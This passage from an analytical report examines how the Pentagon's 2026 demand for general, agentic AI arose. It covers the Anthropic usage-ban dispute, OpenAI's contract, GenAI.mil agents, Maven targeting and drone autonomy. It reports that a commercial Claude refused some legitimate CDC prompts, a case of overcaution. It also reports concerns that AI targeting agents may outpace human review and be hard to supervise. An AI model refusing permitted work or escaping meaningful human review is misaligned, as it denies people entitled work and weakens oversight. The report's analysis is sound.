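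A buyer needs this kind of advice, since a plan based on last year's models would soon be out of date. But a company that sells general models benefits when a customer's strategy calls for them. Suppose a supplier tells the department that agents able to plan a supply operation will be ready within a year, and the next budget includes money for such agents. The request is genuine and may be sensible, but the department would not have made it in that form without the supplier's forecast. Someone who later reads only the budget will see customer demand for agents and miss the supplier's influence on it.

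Wright's method for separating supply from demand requires an outside factor that affects only one of them. A supplier's forecast of its own products is nearly the opposite, because it can change both what the company builds and what the customer asks for. The customer can also influence the supplier. After hearing briefings on military missions, a developer may build something it would not otherwise have thought of, which is ordinary demand pull. The clauses show that this exchange was part of the deal, but not how much advice the companies gave or whether any official followed it.

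Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The objection applies at least as strongly to advice on strategy, because the adviser stands to make the sale.

### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, six months after the awards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy memo, Department of War (2026), set up seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months.

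| Project | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation using AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" on adversaries |
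| GenAI.mil | Giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying agents for office work |

GenAI.mil is the clearest request for generality, since the same models are meant to serve people in every kind of job. Agent Network and Enterprise Agents are explicitly requests for agents. Agent Network covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. One general agent could do all of this work, but a set of agents that each handle one step would fit the description just as well, and so would Drexler's task-focused services. "Decision support" also suggests that a person still decides, at least for part of the chain.

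The purchasing rules are more specific than the projects. The memo requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". This gives suppliers some control over what kind of AI the department gets. If AI companies make each new model better at working alone, the department will receive more agentic models even if no officer asked for them.

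Hegseth also required modular designs so that the department can replace one component without the original contractor's help. He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, because the department must have models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

### The break with Anthropic

The department had made this demand of Anthropic before the strategy appeared. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The usage policy for these customers was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and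 offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts.

In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

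At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or treat it as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

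Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the law he used defines as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

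In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had asked for an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. This is the most persuasive part of the department's case, since no commander wants to wait for a supplier's response. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that uncertainty arises when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

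### OpenAI's deal and the refusal-rate clause

OpenAI signed an amendment covering classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google and xAI soon reached agreements too. Before accepting the department's terms, OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate a deployment on GenAI.mil for "all lawful uses", according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026).

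OpenAI says the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were, partly because its models run only in the cloud and under its own safety systems. The Intercept reads the contract as ultimately allowing any use the government considers legal. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the language, though he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

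The amendment also places OpenAI engineers inside the military, including in combatant commands, to help staff set up and use the models. OpenAI can therefore influence daily use as well as strategy.

The most disputed of the released papers is an earlier version of the OpenAI amendment. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that this version has OpenAI test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a user's request. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes. Safeguards can also block civilian work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked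 with the government to fix the problem. The clause does not specify which refusals the department wanted to reduce.

OpenAI says that the document is a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract does not include it. The department says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. There are reasons for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. Another paper, which both sides signed on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to a version with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the text beneath it. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over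 copyright in a separate case.)

The dispute matters less than it seems in determining what the department wanted, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the clause and the company objected. So the department wanted models that would rarely refuse, even if it never got this in writing.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two different laws. On August 27, 2026, the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and gone beyond what the first law allows. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge also noted that the department may choose any supplier it likes, so the ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's bans.

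The second designation is still in force. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's past decisions made a rehearing likely.

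The department has been replacing Claude. Michael said in September that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Generality, autonomy or freedom from vendor limits

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance made Claude less general by removing a task. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare limited Claude's autonomy, since Claude could assist in combat but not wage it without people. A buyer that mainly wanted generality could have accepted the limit on autonomy, or the reverse. The department rejected both bans, arguing each time that a supplier may not forbid lawful uses.

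Officials' public statements were also mostly about control. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) describes defense officials as irate that Anthropic might have any say over how the Pentagon uses technology. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell even said in February that the department had no interest in the banned uses: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

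If that is true, it is odd that the department would not put it in a contract, since a promise never to do something is easy to make if one does not want to do it. Perhaps the department did want to, but it may also have worried about setting a precedent for other suppliers, about its needs changing during the contract, or about borderline cases, such as a defensive system that has to fire before a person can react. The refusal therefore shows that the department valued keeping its options open, but does not necessarily show that it wanted a general model to run weapons.

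Freedom from vendor limits is thus a separate demand, which a customer could make even for a narrow tool that never acts alone. The demand also fits Drexler's prediction that leaders would want to keep strategic authority even when an AI could decide as well as they could. Here leaders fought hard to keep that authority, though their opponent was a company rather than a machine.

The department also wanted generality, at least in the underlying models. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading company changes every month, and that ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, had different strengths depending on the mission. He was describing a choice among several general models, not a separate model for each mission. There is less evidence about how much autonomy the department wanted. The strategy asks for agents, but the public documents do not show how much these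 agents may do without approval. The department buys weapons with considerable autonomy, but these are single-purpose systems.

### Applying the four tests

Whether the Pentagon asked first differs between agents and contract terms. For agents, the order of events suggests that developers led, though the two sides may have discussed agents privately much earlier. Anthropic released an agent that operates a computer in late 2024, well before the department announced its agentic workflows. OpenAI was also working on defense projects before the awards. The Washington Times (2025) reported in June that OpenAI's head of federal partnerships had projects under way involving the department and the intelligence agencies. Pentagon staff may still have wanted general chatbots without any encouragement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the department's AI center, told DefenseScoop in 2025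 that people in the Pentagon were using frontier models even though policy forbade it, but this was an informed guess.

The "all lawful uses" term is the strongest evidence of demand pull in this case. The department demanded it first, OpenAI hesitated for months, and Anthropic refused. No supplier had an obvious commercial reason to propose a term that gave up its own control.

The contracts don't allow a direct comparison between narrow and general products at similar cost. The department took what it called a "commercial-first" approach. Khlaaf objected that commercial models carry greater security risks than models built for military purposes, so an alternative existed in principle, but the department has published no comparison of price or performance. Its choice between suppliers is more informative, because it gave up a model Hegseth had praised and moved its classified work to other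 models to get the terms it wanted. It may have given up little if the rival models were about as good. Michael says users like ChatGPT "a lot better", but he was defending the decision to drop Claude.

It is too early to know whether use will outlast the mandates, because the strategy is itself a mandate. Future funding for AI systems depends mainly on measures of their use and effect, and exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A program manager can respond to these incentives by finding something for an agent to do. Some demand survived the order to stop using Anthropic's products. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite the ban. The San Francisco ruling mentions news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April.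 The phase-out may have covered some of this use. The use is evidence that agencies wanted a capable model, but it does not show how much autonomy they gave it.

The last test is whether buyers lift their limits as reliability improves. Here the department demanded that a supplier drop its limit before reliability had improved. Amodei had said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and Hegseth accepted in his strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

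The Pentagon rejected a vendor's limits and fought for the right to use AI in any lawful way, but it still set limits of its own. In September 2026 one official told Vincent that government systems did not let staff build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. The official said work that took four hours on those systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This official wanted AI to have more autonomy than the Pentagon allowed.

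## What military staff did with the GenAI.mil assistant

The official was comparing a home subscription with GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff approved versions of commercial AI models. GenAI.mil offers evidence of what more than a million soldiers and office workers do with a general model once they have it, whereas contracts and strategy memos reflect what a few leaders wanted.

### The chatbots it replaced

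Military staff already had chatbots before GenAI.mil. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted troops to have an approved tool so they would not paste sensitive data into public ones. The laboratory used customised versions of public models, reportedly including Gemini and Claude. The Army developed its own chatbot, CamoGPT. It also signed a contract worth up to $49 million for Ask Sage, a service that gives access to many companies' models, as described in the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*.

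The chatbots that GenAI.mil replaced were all general ones, so the switch was not a move from narrow tools to a broad one. The main change was that AI companies now supplied the products directly. The portal opened with Google's Gemini on December 9, 2025, and the Air Force closed NIPRGPT three weeks later, months ahead of schedule. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* quotes a memo to staff acknowledging that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". By early February 2026, every service except the Coast Guard had made the portal its main AI platform, though the Army kept some older models available (DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). ChatGPT and Grok became available on the portal only on August 31, 2026.

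### How many people use it

In June 2026, Emil Michael said that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million (DefenseScoop (2026), *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, also gave 80,000 as the starting figure, but dated it to the beginning of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier than Michael did (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

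Neither version fits the Air Force's figures. NIPRGPT alone had 80,000 users within three months of its release in 2024, and 700,000 people from across the department had used it by the time it closed. The officials may have been repeating an old number or counting only active users. By September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, which is 21 times the officials' starting figure and about 2.4 times the number who had used NIPRGPT.

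Most of the later figures count everyone who has ever used the portal, so the total can only rise, even if many people try it once and never return. A Google executive said it passed 500,000 within a week and a million within a month (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it had almost reached 1.7 million by the start of July, and officials were still giving that figure in late September.

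Michael's 1.5 million was probably a total of this kind, although he described these people as "using AI every day" and Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported them as daily users. The number of prompts makes 1.5 million daily users very unlikely. Two weeks after Michael spoke, CDAO (2026) announced that staff had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in the portal's first six months. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 550,000 a day, and some people must send several. *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026), published in late May, gave a count of 57 million, or about 350,000 a day.

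Mazol estimated in September that about half a million people use generative AI "pretty much every day". That is high compared with the spring prompt counts, but possible if use grew over the summer. In the same week, the department's top AI officer said that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is more than the total number of people who had supposedly ever used it. The total may have been out of date, or the weekly figure may have counted some people once for each model they used. Mazol's half million is the most useful figure for judging demand, although it is one official's rough estimate.

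### What the "agents" do

On March 10, 2026, Google added a feature called Agent Designer. Users can describe the assistant they want in ordinary language, have Agent Designer set it up, and share it with colleagues. In Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) presented it as a way to automate "repetitive, multi-step administrative tasks".

Staff built more than 40,000 agents in the first week and have since built over half a million, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google. The larger number is plausible, since the CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" in June. But the number of agents built is a poor measure of use, because making one is free and takes little effort.

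Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) has better figures. By mid-April there were 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. The average was 11 sessions per agent, but a popular agent can have thousands a week, so most must have had far fewer than 11, and many were probably experiments. Staff were running about 180,000 sessions a week by then, so at most one in seven of the portal's 1.3 million users ran an agent in a given week. The average since the launch was at least 220,000 sessions a week, so use had fallen somewhat after the initial rush.

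Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others turn images into memos or analyse financial data. Kelly's examples include drafting award submissions and breaking a large goal into a checklist. Google also supplied eight ready-made agents, including one that checks proposed actions against the national defense strategy (Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*). At a workshop on Tinker Air Force Base, instructors showed how to make an agent that answers questions from a single document, such as the uniform rules.

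All of these agents produce something for a person to read. None of the examples involves sending an order, paying a bill or changing an official record. The user starts each session and should review the draft before submitting it. Most of these agents would be L1 on deVadoss's scale, meaning agents that draft. Where they fall between a narrow tool and a bounded agent depends on how many steps they complete before returning an answer.

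Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, told Nextgov that the portal was changing from a chat interface into a platform that "can run tasks on its own". The published examples show little of this, though the portal may be heading that way. The official who complained in September that staff could not build agents presumably meant agents that carry out tasks, since staff had by then built several hundred thousand agents that draft text.

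### How much use followed orders

On the day GenAI.mil opened, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and people in one Army office wondered whether they had been hacked. Hegseth told all staff to start using the portal in their work immediately and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *The era of GenAI.mil is here. Users have mixed reactions*). The Navy later made the portal mandatory for its users. The department also created a task force that places technical experts in units to get more people using the portal (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*).

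DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* quotes Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, who described staff as "pressurized to use it" and leaders as "cattle-driving" everything into the portal. He also said the department had lost good people through a resignation program while the war with Iran added to its work. A short-staffed team with a report due to Congress has a reason to use AI even without an order.

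Staff also had few alternatives. In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* described GenAI.mil as the only approved AI platform. That was nearly true for the Air Force but an overstatement for the Army.

Kliger, however, called the growth "organic" and said that the department did not prescribe how people used the tools. He was defending his own program, but Hegseth's order that everyone use AI every day does seem to have had little force. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he did not feel forced to use GenAI.mil and would not until he got specific instructions. Nine months after the order, about 1.3 million of the 3 million people with access had apparently never tried the portal. Glassman pointed out that many of the department's workers, such as mechanics, do not spend their days at a computer.

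NIPRGPT gives the best idea of demand before the order. It was an experiment, and a senior Army official recalled that earlier AI programs felt more optional than GenAI.mil, yet 700,000 people tried NIPRGPT. If they all moved to the new portal, they make up about 40% of its 1.7 million users. The other million arrived after Hegseth's order and after the department had put a well-known commercial model on every desktop, so it is impossible to say how many came because of the order. Michael's explanation was that people already used AI in their private lives and knew what it could do. Some staff told DefenseScoop that colleagues had been using commercial models for work before the portal opened. So there was real demand for a general chatbot before the order.

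### Scarce computing as a reason for smaller models

Heavy use also put pressure on computing capacity. At a conference on September 22, 2026, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, complained that AI "is getting put into everything" and said this scared him, mainly because there was not enough capacity. Harper reports that he wanted the department to choose models more deliberately, so that each was "fit for purpose", with the right size and scope for its use. The aim was to reduce the cost of inference, the computing a model needs each time it answers.

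Sending simpler requests to a small model could save a lot of money. If, hypothetically, the small model cost a tenth as much to run as a frontier model and could handle 80% of requests, this would cut the total cost by 72%. Writing a job description, one of the uses Michael mentioned, should rarely need the most capable model.

Michael had raised the same problem in June, when the department was requesting nearly $30 billion for computing in fiscal 2027. Secret work has to run on isolated systems, so it cannot simply use spare commercial capacity.

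If the department follows Stanley's advice, it will use smaller models because computing is scarce, regardless of what staff prefer. Limited supply would then be pushing the department toward more specialised AI. This would also conflict with the January strategy, which emphasises getting the latest models quickly. However, smaller models are not necessarily narrower, since a small language model can still draft, summarise and translate.

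### The four tests

Staff wanted a general chatbot at work before the department provided one, which is evidence that demand pulled toward general tools. But there is no sign that ordinary staff had asked for Agent Designer, the agent-building tool, before Google supplied it. According to Google's sponsored page, Stanley expected people to build only a handful of agents. If so, staff liked the feature more than their leaders had predicted, but only after Google had offered it.

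The department did not offer staff a choice between GenAI.mil and narrow products at similar cost. Ask Sage required a paid subscription after a trial period, while GenAI.mil appears to be free to users. Within GenAI.mil, though, users can choose between the general chat and a custom agent. They had sent 57 million prompts by May, or about 2.4 million a week. Agents could account for half of these prompts only if the average agent session took about seven, so ordinary chat probably gets most of the use.

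The order still stands, so it is too early to know whether use would continue without it. The half million regular users are a good sign, since someone who only wanted to comply could log in once and never return. But commanders still want to see AI in use, and no unit has had to decide whether the portal is worth paying for from its own budget.

The department has published no error rates and no figures on how often reviewers change a draft, so it is hard to tell whether staff relax their supervision as the models improve. Michael said that AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that it is still unclear whether the work is any good. A person with five hours cannot repeat 200 hours of work, so the review must be fairly light. Staff may therefore be trusting the AI more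 than the rule about reviewing drafts suggests, even though no one has formally given it more autonomy.

### A general model made into narrow tools

One reading is that staff used a general model to make narrow tools. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes the agents as "narrow, task-specific assistants". Similarly, a Navy recruiting employee used Gemini to build a database for managing personnel and accounts. This is what one would expect if, as Drexler argued in 2023, general models make specialised products cheaper.

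Some experienced users also wanted to restrict the model's sources. The older military chatbots could answer from documents a unit had selected, but Gemini drew on web content by default. A defense official told DefenseScoop that this was "catastrophic for accuracy". The official considered a general model more useful when it relied on a small set of trusted documents.

This reading has several problems. Most use is probably ordinary chat, in which the model remains general. The department has also replaced a narrow tool, GAMECHANGER, with the general portal. GAMECHANGER was a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and in June 2026 the CDAO closed it and began moving its data into GenAI.mil. Users had only a test version of the replacement at first, so the change looks more like a management decision than a response to what they wanted.

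The third and most serious problem is that staff may have built narrow agents because the portal allowed little else, in which case their choices don't show whether they wanted general ones. The portal ran on unclassified networks and, according to the official who used Claude at home, could not connect to an inbox.

A better test would be to let agents use email, calendars and databases, and see whether staff still build a separate one for each task. If they did, the narrow-tools reading would be much stronger. If they combined their agents into one assistant and kept widening its permissions, that reading would be wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military-Specific AI Tools Aim to Ease Admin Workload* describes a marketplace of 450 agents for military paperwork. If a unit paid for one of these when it could use GenAI.mil for free, that would also show a real preference for a narrow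 tool.

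## Autonomy in single-purpose military systems

The Pentagon was buying AI for specific military jobs years before it opened GenAI.mil. Two of these jobs, finding targets and guiding drones, help distinguish demand for autonomy from demand for generality. Drones are the clearer case, because Maven, the main targeting system, started with one task and now performs many others.

### Maven's growth from one task to many

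During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven as a program for labelling drone imagery, according to LexisNexis' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the software that came out of the project. The software combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. On the same screen, an operator picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches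 the result. On deVadoss's scale this is mostly L2, where the system prepares an action for a person to approve.

Maven saves a lot of labor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people where that cell had needed more than 2,000. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

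Many people were working at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, Maven has more autonomy in practice than its approval step suggests.

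The number of Maven Smart System users has grown quickly. Vincent (2025) reported more than 20,000 active users in May 2025. Harper (2026) reported that James Mazol put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the increase to the war and said "everybody wants this".

The war may have mattered less than Mazol suggests. Palantir says that Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September, so growth was probably about as fast before the war as during it. Some of the growth also came from commanders deciding to hand out accounts. The Marine Corps, for example, widened its license from October 1 (Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

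Maven has also become broader. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*), and Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The military took a narrow tool and kept widening it, which shows real demand for breadth, but it seems to want one place for its data rather than a system that accepts any goal.

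### Language models and agents inside Maven

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a separate layer of software. The model was Claude until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. One tool analyses documents that users upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that have access to military information and tools. An unnamed intelligence official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models make targeting five times as fast, in addition to a larger, tenfold gain from computer vision, which is the narrower technology.

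The Pentagon launched Agent Network, its project for battle-management agents, in June 2026. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

This is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, which works out the best action and leaves a person to carry it out. The agents still have some autonomy, because nobody has to start each search, and they influence the decision by determining which options the commander sees. Supervising them may also be difficult. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official outside the program said that keeping track of every agent's performance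 was a major challenge, and expected that governing all of the department's agents would be nearly impossible.

### Why drones need to work alone

Militaries have much stronger reasons to make a machine autonomous when it works at a distance from its operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies the radio link as the critical weakness of today's drones. A pilot needs the link to steer, identify the target and fire. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

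A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army that wants to send ten times as many drones must find ten times as many crews or let software do some of the work. People also cannot process data from thousands of machines as fast as a battle may require.

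Even mediocre software can be worth having. In a hypothetical attack, an army launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them before they reach their targets. Pilots hit targets with 30 of the other 40. If onboard software can finish the attack after the link fails, and succeeds half the time, it adds another 30 hits. That doubles the total, even though the software is less accurate than the pilots, who succeed three-quarters of the time.

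A military unit that has lost contact with a drone cannot have a person check its decisions, as an office can with an invoice agent, so the unit may accept autonomy long before the software is as good as a person. This comparison leaves out the harm from hitting the wrong people, which is the best reason to keep an operator and could outweigh the extra hits that autonomy makes possible.

None of these reasons requires a general agent. A drone that has to follow a vehicle for the last few hundred meters gains nothing from being able to write documents, and a larger model would add cost and use more power on a machine that may fly only once.

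### How narrow the onboard software is

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of how armies use this technology under pressure. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. CSIS reports that AI is already routinely used there for recognising targets and helping with navigation, each of which covers one part of a flight.

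CSIS also reports that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. Russia's V2U has come closest. But elsewhere in the same paper, CSIS says Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the V2U may be a borderline case.

Frontline demand has also produced broad software, though it runs on the ground rather than in drones. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It gained applications one at a time as units needed them, and now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports from civilians. Russian units developed similar software in much the same way. Delta is general in that it brings many kinds of work together, but people still direct the fighting.

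### US programs and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is trying to catch up in unmanned systems. In the Department of War's June memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth wrote that the country "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale", while its adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year. The memo put a single manager in charge of most drones, robotic ground vehicles, uncrewed boats and counter-drone weapons. The manager reports directly to the deputy secretary, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026).

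The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced an earlier drone program called Replicator in late 2025, started with $225 million. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, or 240 times as much, though Congress may provide a different amount. The Pentagon has also been speeding up its purchases of attack drones, with a test called the Gauntlet in February 2026 (Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*).

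In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. The target is for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo of November 30 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but the two officials who wrote the memo noted that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

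The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". But an unmanned drone that a pilot steers by radio has very little autonomy, so much of the planned spending could go to cheap machines that people fly. Hegseth's June memo does list software for autonomy and swarming as a separate category, so the department wants some autonomy, but the budget total doesn't show how much.

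### US policy on autonomy in weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. According to CSIS, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further help from an operator. The directive sets rules for testing and requires that people be able to step in if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Lethal autonomous systems also need approval from senior officials, according to The Cipher Brief. The 2023 version created a working group to help with reviews for this approval (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023)).

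Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained the 2023 update to reporters, said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work (Breaking Defense).

There is little evidence that the directive has slowed US drone purchases. A drone whose operator chooses the target is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above, so the special review cannot explain why the country was slow to buy ordinary drones. CSIS describes the current drone programs as funded and moving fast. It considers the software that coordinates drones the weak point, and blames grand plans that take years to reach the troops and too much effort spent connecting old systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has tried to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons,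 but slow approval is a problem with purchasing in general.

The directive could still have held back the most autonomous weapons. Officers might not propose weapons that need a senior review, and companies might not build them, but the purchase figures wouldn't show either decision. CSIS thinks Russia moved faster partly because it lacked ethical and regulatory limits.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS wants the new definition to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons. This would matter if a system like Maven began to choose targets and assign drones without an operator. A review of the drone alone would then miss the decision to kill, because the targeting software would make it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favors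 updating the definitions, but not replacing them.

### Applying the four tests

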